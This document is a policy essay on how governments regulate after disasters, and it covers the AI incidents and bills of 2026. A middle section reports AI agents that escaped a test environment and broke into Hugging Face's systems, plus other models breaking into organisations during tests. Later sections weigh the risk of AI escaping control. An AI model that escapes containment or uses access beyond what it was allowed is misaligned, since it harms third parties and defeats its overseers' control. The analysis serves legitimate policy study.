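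Some governments replace rules after a disaster, so counting pages of regulation can miss the most important change. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved away from detailed prescriptions and required each operator to set out the hazards of its own installation and show how it would control them. It gave the job of checking this to the workplace-safety regulator instead of the energy department.

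The same accident can also produce opposite results in neighbouring countries. After Fukushima, Germany returned to closing its reactors, while France kept most of its reactors running and added emergency equipment. Germany already had an anti-nuclear protest movement and a closure plan. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors run by a state-controlled company.

### Boilers and airliners

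Tightening a rule after a second failure is not evidence of overregulation if the stricter rule works. American steamboats followed Crawford's cycle almost exactly. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress required inspections that year, but left district judges to choose the inspectors and barely defined "safe". In July 1852 at least 70 people died when the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing a rival, was wrecked on the Hudson. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a law requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers.

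The first steamboat safety law had been too weak, and people who demanded more inspection were right. The historian John Burke found that deaths from steamboat explosions fell sharply after 1852. But enforcement still depended on local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. Inspection failed again in 1904, when fire on the *General Slocum* killed more than 1,000 people in New York a few weeks after an inspector had passed its rotten life jackets.

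Airlines are a better-measured success. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulation was not the only reason, since engines, radar and the reporting of near misses also improved. Decades of rules written after crashes evidently did not stop flying from becoming cheap and common. From 1978 the American government also began abolishing its controls on fares and routes, even as the industry's safety rules became stricter.

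Aviation also has rules of doubtful value. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Their families lobbied Congress, which passed a law in 2010 that led to a general requirement of 1,500 flying hours for new airline co-pilots, up from about 250. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning, and the law's provisions on training and fatigue were more relevant to the crash. Regional airlines say the hours rule makes pilots scarce. The families and the largest pilots' union have defended it, and Congress left it in place in 2024.

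The Federal Aviation Administration has also refused a popular rule because of the unseen harm it would do. After an infant held on a parent's lap died in a 1989 crash in Iowa, accident investigators asked the agency to require a separate seat for every child under two. The agency gave its final refusal in 2005. It had calculated that the price of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive instead, and that more children would die on the roads than the seats would save. The Friedmans thought an official's incentives would prevent this kind of weighing, but the agency did it even though the infant was an identifiable victim of not having the rule.

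### Software security

For decades, no general law stopped American software companies from selling insecure products. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world and led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The next month, the NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage. That year, the credit agency Equifax lost the personal data of about 147 million people. Congress did not pass a general law on software or data security in response to any of these failures.

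Most of the victims lost money or time, and many never knew which company's mistake had exposed them. The public could also blame the attackers. Western governments, for example, blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Deaths are hard to attribute to an attack. In 2020, ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance carrying a woman who later died. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

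Where an agency already had the power to act, it did so quickly. In May 2021 ransomware led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down a major fuel pipeline on the American east coast, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, issued binding orders. Broader rules came slowly and mostly from outside the United States. Britain began enforcing minimum security standards for connected consumer devices in April 2024. That year the European Union adopted a law covering most products with digital parts. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Software's long exemption now looks temporary, at least in Europe.

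### What seems to separate the cases

Four conditions recur:

- **Identifiable victims.** The Colgan families could testify in Congress year after year. People whose data Equifax lost had little reason to.
- **A ready-made proposal.** Shannon's review system, the oil-spill bills and the German closure plan all existed before the failures that brought them into force. A legislature in a hurry takes what is on the shelf, which may or may not address the cause.
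- **An existing agency.** The pipeline orders took weeks because nobody had to create a regulator first.
- **Organised losers.** By this political scientists mean people who lose from a new rule and can fight it together. Banks and oil companies qualify. They seem to affect how long a rule lasts more than whether it passes, since the public's anger outweighs them at first.

The table applies these conditions to six of the cases.

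| Failure | Identifiable victims | Proposal ready | Agency in place | Organised losers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Law in two years, rules loosened from 2019 |
| Enron and WorldCom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak at first | Law within months, exemptions added later |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong | Agency rules, partly relaxed after three years |
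| Colgan Air crash | Yes | Partly | Yes | Moderate | Law in 18 months, hours rule still in force |
| Infant's death in Iowa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | No rule |
| Equifax data loss | Weak | Yes | Partly | Strong | No general federal law |

The infant's death shows that the first three conditions aren't enough. The Colgan case suggests that an organised group must also gain from keeping the rule. Pilots had a financial interest in the hours requirement, while no comparable group steadily defended strict rules on oil wells. Six cases can't establish any of this, and whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, so hindsight bias makes it easy to decide that a proposal was "ready".

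### Failures that left no trace

Famous disasters are a biased sample of failures because a disaster often becomes famous through the law that followed it. Few people would remember the 107 people who died from liquid sulfanilamide if Congress had not changed drug law the next year. Suppose 20 out of 100 serious failures led to major new rules, and historians have written about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80. A reader of those histories would find that 75 percent of the failures (15 out of 20) produced new rules, when the rate among all 100 was 20 percent.

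A sample limited to disasters that led to legislation can't show which conditions matter. If every disaster in it had sympathetic victims, they will seem to be the cause of the legislation, but the forgotten failures may have had sympathetic victims too. Examples of lasting rules are subject to a similar bias, because critics collect rules that outlived their purpose and have little reason to write about a ban that lapsed quietly after a few months.

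A fair test would start with a list of failures chosen by size, such as every accident that killed more than 50 people in a given industry, and track both the failures and any resulting rules for decades. *Policy Shock* comes closer to this by comparing countries that reacted differently to the same crisis, but all of its crises were already famous. Two steamboat disasters suggest how much such a list could change the findings. Congress passed a law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster killed about 70 people near New York City. It took six years to pass one after the *Sultana* disaster, which killed more than twenty times as many people in the month the Civil War was ending and Lincoln was assassinated.

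## AI incidents and government responses up to late 2026

The outcomes of the steamboat and oil-spill cases are known, which makes it easy to pick the ones that suit an argument. The AI case was still unfinished in December 2026. That July, software agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and members of Congress began citing the break-in as a reason to regulate. Following events from the break-in onward avoids choosing a failure because of the law it produced. This account begins earlier, however, because governments had already been writing rules for AI for years.

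### Rules before any disaster

The EU regulated AI even though no AI accident before 2026 had killed people on the scale of thalidomide or the *Sultana*, so visible failures are not the only thing that leads to regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added a chapter on them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT became popular.

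The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. But the European Commission had published its plans for AI eleven months earlier, so the resignation can at most have strengthened its case.

An amateur analyst's count of AI regulatory events between 2015 and 2025 suggests the pattern is general. The events averaged 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 (roughly 14 in eight years) and 1.00 a month afterwards (roughly 37 in three years). News coverage of AI was unusually favourable during the second period, so governments may have been reacting more to the technology's prominence than to any harm.

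The count is weak evidence about causes. The analyst's statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether laws, news coverage and the technology were growing together. With only one launch to study, anything else that changed after 2022 could explain the rise. The analyst also coded the events by hand, and the total includes every kind of event, so it doesn't measure how strict the rules were. Some of the later events were probably stages of the AI Act, which was already in progress.

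American states also acted before a catastrophe. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and takes effect in January 2027.

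### Two models suspended for 18 days

In the spring of 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* gives this ability as the reason President Trump, who had resisted most AI regulation, signed an executive order on 2 June. The order invited developers to give the government 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over fears for American competitiveness. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the version he signed required no licence or clearance.

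Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much more drastic step, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had launched days before. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models because it could not easily restrict use by nationality. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order.

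The public knew of no accident involving either model at the time, so the order was a precaution taken before any visible harm. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the order to 12 June and its withdrawal to 30 June. Italy's data-protection authority had acted similarly in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after launch and let it return roughly four weeks later. Officials in both countries could act quickly because they used powers they already had.

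Both bans also affected products that people were already using. Unlike patients waiting for an unapproved drug, these users knew what they had lost, which may have helped keep the bans short. But the bans may have ended because officials got what they wanted, since OpenAI made changes before Italy lifted its ban, and Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department before the department withdrew its order.

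In late June, OpenAI introduced another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that the vetting framework promised in the June order did not exist yet. Officials had therefore influenced the release, but no American regulator had reviewed and licensed the model.

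### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its agents, programs that use an AI model to perform tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

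The known damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal data and several credentials, but found no sign that it had altered the models or software that other people download. The event alarmed people mainly because of what it implied about control over more capable systems.

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. The Friedmans assumed that harm from a new product would be visible, but the public learned about these break-ins only when the company reported them, so nobody outside could blame Anthropic before then. Companies that expect blame have a reason not to disclose such incidents, which is one argument for making reporting compulsory.

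After a drug disaster, reporters can look for the official who approved the drug, but no official had approved these AI agents. The agents had also escaped from an internal test, which a law requiring approval before sale might not have covered. The blame fell mainly on the companies. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

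It isn't clear that this blame depended on hindsight. OpenAI knew before the test that it had reduced its safeguards. But the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, and a critic who now finds the escape obvious may be overestimating how predictable it was. A fair judgement would depend on how OpenAI had tested the barriers and what it had expected the agents to do. Hawley's letter asked OpenAI for details of the breach, and the answers could help.

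Legislators also blamed Congress for doing nothing. "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously," Senator Mark Kelly wrote in September. No official was responsible for approving AI systems, so none could respond to a failure by approving the next ones more slowly. Any added caution had to come from the companies, new laws or agencies using powers meant for something else.

### Which bills came first

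Several bills that supporters presented as answers to the break-in were older than it was.

| Proposal | When it appeared | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate AI safety bill (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Revision of a bill from 2023 | Reported drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing harm from their models |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft released 4 June, bill introduced 23 July | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model in an emergency |
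| AI Kill Switch Act | Text dated 13 July, bill introduced 23 July | Require developers to be able to shut down their models, and let the government order a shutdown |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced 21 July | Create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
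| Hawley's liability proposal | Announced 29 September | Make firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment |

The June date that Crowell & Moring gives for the FRONTIER Act, mentioned earlier, is the date of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the draft already dealt with audits and with federal law overriding state law. The draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the break-in could have affected when they introduced the bill, but the basic design predates the break-in.

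Statements by one sponsor, Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, suggest that the incident gave her a new argument for a policy she already supported, much as the thalidomide scandal provided a new argument for Kefauver's bill. In June she defended the draft by warning against "falling behind China" through a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July she still mentioned America's adversaries, but she also pointed to the model that had broken out "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

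The strictest rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, would apply to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would report at least every six months. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

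The bill also tries to account for lost benefits by treating a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. But a verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed failed to meet that standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill does not list being too strict as a reason for revoking a licence. A verifier that fears for its licence would have the same reason for caution as the Friedmans' drug official, although the developer, which chooses and hires the verifier, would press it to be less strict.

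The two best-known bills would probably have made little difference to the July incident. The FRONTIER Act would give a company 72 hours to report a loss of control once it had good reason to believe one had happened. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) says OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July. OpenAI announced its role that same day, so a 72-hour deadline would not have brought the announcement forward. A power to shut down a model would also have been of little use during the several days that July when nobody knew whose model was causing the trouble.

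The Kill Switch Act responds more directly to the suspension of Anthropic's models. In a 2026 press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. A clear legal power with graduated steps would have suited that case better. The bill's supporters evidently disagreed about whether the crisis had already come. The sponsors present the Hugging Face attack as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical, while a supporter quoted in the release praises Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

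The September proposals were more plausibly reactions to the break-in. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it by name, and Hawley's proposal specifically covered AI agents that hack into other people's systems. But most of the people who wrote bills after the incident were already interested in the subject. Hawley, for example, had an earlier bill with Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

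### A stalled bill, an accord and an election

The broadest calls for new rules came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, following a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. In early September he said he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said the reaction was wider than after earlier warnings and drew in lawmakers who seldom took part in the debate. The July incident may have made them more willing to believe Coxon, but its effect can't be separated from that of his warning.

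The companies joined in. That week OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

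The House was due to leave after the week of 14 September and not return until after the midterm elections, so there was little time in any case. Senator John Kennedy had a narrower plan, a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the elections would be "impossible". By 29 September the main Senate talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican leading them with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said the two parties did not agree on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

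That same day Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It called for layers of internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In Weaver's terms, the accord let the president show he was acting on AI while keeping binding rules off the agenda. It could still affect how the companies behave, and it left room for later regulation.

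In November the Democrats won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Many of them had promised stricter rules, and about a quarter of voters had called data centres crucial to their vote. But Trump remained president, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill he opposed would need dozens of Republican supporters. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

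Democrats disagreed about who should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties planned to study the causes of AI failures and advise Congress after each one. If the caucus succeeds, later bills may better fit the failures they cite.

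None of the bills in the table had become law by 4 December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus yet on what a final law should contain. Members had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. This matters when counting rules, because a federal law that replaced several stricter state laws could leave companies with fewer obligations.

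### Fake nude images and chatbots for teenagers

Congress moved much faster on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Its Senate sponsors introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

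The deepfake law's Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, whose talks on frontier AI stalled in 2026. The deepfake bill had victims who could testify, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the images. The frontier AI bill would protect people who had not yet been harmed, and it would impose costs on some of the country's most valuable companies. The deepfake law's quick passage is not a sign of overreaction, because banning these images sacrifices very little that is useful.

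Other governments reacted even faster after users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real women and children around the start of 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after xAI promised restrictions. The EU also banned AI systems that produce such material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

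Several state laws also followed identifiable harm. In October 2025 California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The bill's supporters included a mother whose teenage son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. Because therapy is expensive and hard to find, the Illinois ban may leave some people without help, but nobody can identify them. In this respect the ban resembles the Friedmans' drug cases more closely than the deepfake laws do.

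Speakers at a June 2026 panel, held before the Hugging Face attack in July, anticipated some of this. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Gill Whitehead of Oxford University pointed to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more incidents to bring more regulation. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to new rules. Their predictions are slightly more credible because hindsight can't have shaped them. But the speakers also discussed cyberattacks as a possible trigger for regulation, and by December the July attack had not led to a federal law.

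### When the cost of caution has advocates

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July moved the start to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported. Companies had complained about the cost of complying, and the technical standards they needed were not ready. The same law contained the ban on sexual deepfakes, whose victims are easier to identify than the people the postponed rules would protect.

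The EU postponed these duties rather than repealing them, and its rules on general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025. Still, it was relaxing its timetable before most of the duties had taken effect. This is hard to reconcile with a ratchet and fits Coffee's sine curve better, although he expected the weakening to come after a crisis had passed.

In the United States, the main argument for restraint in regulating AI was competition with China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China", and Senator Rick Scott made the same point repeatedly. Trump has also treated the AI industry as essential to the American stock market. These arguments change the usual politics of mistaken refusals because people can easily picture a fall in share prices or a rival country that might pull ahead, while the benefits lost to a refusal are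 normally hard to picture.

Under the expected-blame rule, an official is too cautious when the public counts only part of the benefit lost by blocking a product. If fear of China makes people count the whole loss, that bias disappears. But if they think the loss is twice as large as it is, and the possible harm and benefit are actually equal, the official will approve products with up to a 67 percent chance of harm, including some that do more harm than good on average. Making lost benefits visible therefore corrects the bias only if people judge their size reasonably well.

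Nobody quoted at the hearing estimated how much an audit or an incident report would slow an American company. A modest reporting duty might have a negligible effect on the race with China, while a long ban on new models could have a large one. The same rivalry can also justify more regulation. In November, worries about China prompted a push for tighter controls on exports of AI chips. After a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese agent, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad.

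### How much the break-in changed

By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths, and the Colgan Air families waited 18 months for a law. The absence of a federal law by then shows that the response was not automatic, but doesn't show that it had failed.

The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. After the election, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it to require more incident reports and to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. The bill was getting stricter, but Trahan was also about to join the majority, which would have improved her bargaining position even if no AI model had escaped from a test.

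A researcher could learn more by comparing the June draft with the July text line by line. Any additions could be a response to the break-in, but the sponsors had also asked experts and the public for comments between the two versions. The researcher could also check whether legislators who had shown no previous interest in AI supported the bills more often after July than before. Even then, any later support would be hard to attribute to the break-in alone, because Coxon's warning in September and the campaign over data centres could also have influenced legislators.

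The FRONTIER Act's sponsors published the first draft six weeks before anyone outside the companies knew about the Hugging Face attack. If Congress passes the act in 2027, people may still remember it as a response to the attack.

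## Whether harmful approvals should weigh more for advanced AI

Critics often say that regulators count a death from a harmful approval more heavily than a death from a mistaken refusal. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could do far more harm than any single model could do good, for example by helping someone start a pandemic or by escaping its developers' control. If those fears are realistic, a regulator could count every death equally and still refuse models that would probably do good.

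### The 1 percent threshold

This example applies the expected-blame rule when the public sees both kinds of mistake equally well. If the possible harm is 100 times the benefit, approval is right only when the chance of harm is below 1/101, or just under 1 percent. If an official refuses 100 models that each have a 2 percent chance of causing such harm, on average 98 of those refusals are mistakes. She is still right to refuse them all, because she gives up 98 benefits to avoid two disasters whose combined harm is as large as 200 benefits.

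Her caution comes entirely from the size of the harm. If she counts the full harm and then multiplies it by five because people would blame her for it, her threshold falls to about 0.2 percent, and she returns to the bias the Friedmans described.

Nobody can measure the inputs well. The table shows the average net value of approving a model, with the benefit of a good model set to 1.

| Chance of harm | Harm is 10 times the benefit | Harm is 100 times the benefit | Harm is 1,000 times the benefit |
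|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.99 | +0.90 | −0.001 |
| 1% | +0.89 | −0.01 | −9.0 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −4.1 | −49 |

When the harm is 100 times the benefit, approval is clearly right if the chance of harm is 0.1 percent and clearly wrong if it is 5 percent. Well-informed people could easily disagree by that much, and no crash record or clinical trial can settle which estimate is right. *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is hard to quantify because nothing like it has happened. It also warns that leaving such outcomes out can seriously skew an analysis.

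The size of the harm is no easier to estimate. In *Book Reviews* (2005), the law professor Jonathan Wiener examined the American judge Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. Posner assumed 12 billion lives, half of them not yet born, at $50,000 each. American agencies were then using about $7 million a life for health rules, which would raise the total to $84 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $600 million using Posner's value per life and $84 billion using the agencies' value.

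Posner chose the low figure to show that some precautions were worthwhile even at that value. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help either, because every route to extinction, however far-fetched, would then justify unlimited spending, and a government would have no way to choose between them.

### When nobody knows the odds

A regulator can sometimes decide without exact numbers. The essay *‘We simply do not know’* describes a hypothetical technology that would do $500 million of harm and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the harm. This method fails for advanced AI if the plausible harms and benefits both range from almost nothing to enormous.

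Some philosophers would then use the maximin rule, which ignores the odds and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Stephen Gardiner's example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits the rule to cases that meet three conditions: there are no reliable odds, the chooser cares little about the gains she gives up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

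Advanced AI may meet the first and third conditions, but it's hard to argue that it meets the second. As the essay points out, eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that spent money to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have none left to address a terrible but lesser hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. Earlier writers applied such reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date, according to the essay. Germany replaced reactors with coal, which shows how a precaution can itself do harm.

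Yet the essay ends by defending strong protective measures against AI and other threats when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Its response to the risk that society takes too many precautions is "well, so be it." This dismisses the risk too quickly, since the essay has just explained how excessive precautions could leave people poor. The defence is more convincing for a modest safety test than for a ban on new models.

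Malladi's regulator, who also ignores the odds, would compromise. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth −100 and the status quo is worth 0, she allows 1/101 of full use, perhaps as a small trial. In Malladi's formula, however, a trial at 1 percent of full scale risks 1 percent of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for a drug with side effects but wrong for a catastrophe that a single user could start or a model that could escape from the trial.

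### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave a reason for delay that applies even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still develop it next year, but once it has built there, it cannot get the wilderness back. If it will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

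Suppose an AI model would bring $10 billion of benefits in each of two years, but has a 20 percent chance of doing $60 billion of permanent damage instead. Releasing it now is worth $4 billion on average (80 percent of $20 billion minus 20 percent of $60 billion), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of research would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the regulator could wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth $8 billion on average (80 percent of one year's benefits), twice as much as releasing it now.

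This result depends on the research being informative. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. If the regulator learned nothing about the model during a year of waiting, she would lose half the benefits and still face the same risk. Release would then have a negative value, so she would refuse it, and the delay would have cost $4 billion.

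AI falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers can test an unreleased model for its ability to design a pathogen, but they may need millions of users to discover how it affects elections or children. Kalra and Groves made a similar point about driverless cars.

The harm from delay can be irreversible too. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. If a regulator delays a model that would have helped to find a treatment, people who die before the treatment exists gain nothing from the model's later approval. In the example, if the first year's benefits were above $15 billion instead of $10 billion, immediate release would be better than waiting, even with perfect research.

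Delaying an advanced model and approving one that causes extinction can both lead to permanent losses, but the losses may differ in scale. A year's delay hurts the people the model would have helped that year, while extinction would also end every later chance to help anyone. However, a delay could also have lasting effects if it let a less careful company or country take the lead.

Preventing one catastrophe can also make another more likely. Wiener's 2005 review gives the example that trying to deflect an asteroid could make the collision worse. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a natural pandemic, and advanced AI would halve it. Each year of delay would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. Assuming the two catastrophes are equally bad, a year's delay reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more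 than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has reliable estimates of either number, but an analysis that includes only the dangers of release will favour delay even when delay raises the total risk.

### Disasters with no earlier victims

The ratchet argument predicts too much regulation after visible failures. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that governments neglect rare catastrophes because no visible failure has prompted them to act. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and they can't recall something that has never happened. They also become numb when the number of possible victims is very large. Wiener thinks the best reason to act in advance is that society cannot learn from experience, which he distinguishes from mere uncertainty. A government can tolerate some mistakes about an uncertain but limited danger, because it can correct its rules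 after the first accident.

The first Moon landing shows how a visible danger to a few people can outweigh an invisible danger to everyone. NASA planned to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts in 1969 in case they brought back harmful microbes. When their capsule landed in rough seas and grew hot inside, the recovery team opened the hatch, releasing the capsule's air before the quarantine had properly begun. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance of lunar microbes and a one-in-10,000 chance that any such microbes would kill everyone if they escaped. With about 3.6 billion people on Earth, opening the hatch to make three astronauts safer would have caused 3,600 deaths on average.

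Those odds are invented, and the real danger may have been far smaller. But the case also shows how outcome bias can make a risky decision look better than it was. The Moon turned out to have no dangerous microbes, so hardly anyone criticised the decision. A company that released a dangerous model would look equally sensible if no harm followed.

Blame can't deter people from causing a harm that would destroy the institutions that assign blame. Suppose again that the harm is 100 times the benefit, and that the public sees only a fifth of lost benefits. An official who expected full blame for a disaster would approve a model only if the chance of disaster was below 0.2 percent, when the right threshold is about 1 percent. But if the chance that anyone could hold her to account after the disaster were only one in 1,000, her threshold would rise to 67 percent. Fear of blame would then do very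 little to restrain her, though she would have other reasons to refuse, including her own survival.

The same problem arises with disasters far smaller than extinction, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but its shareholders expect to lose only $10 billion. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one participant accepts that liability deters large disasters only when they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. A company that fears being sued over another break-in like the one at Hugging Face has a reason to contain its agents, which may also prevent something worse. But smaller incidents might not precede the design of a new pathogen.

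It is less clear whether the public neglects catastrophic AI risk. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers nobody has experienced. But his 2005 review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare dangers they dread. Fiction has given people vivid images of AI disasters, and the break-in at Hugging Face drew Congress's attention although it injured nobody. The lack of victims may still help explain why no bill had passed by early December.

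### How much evidence to demand

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to collect.

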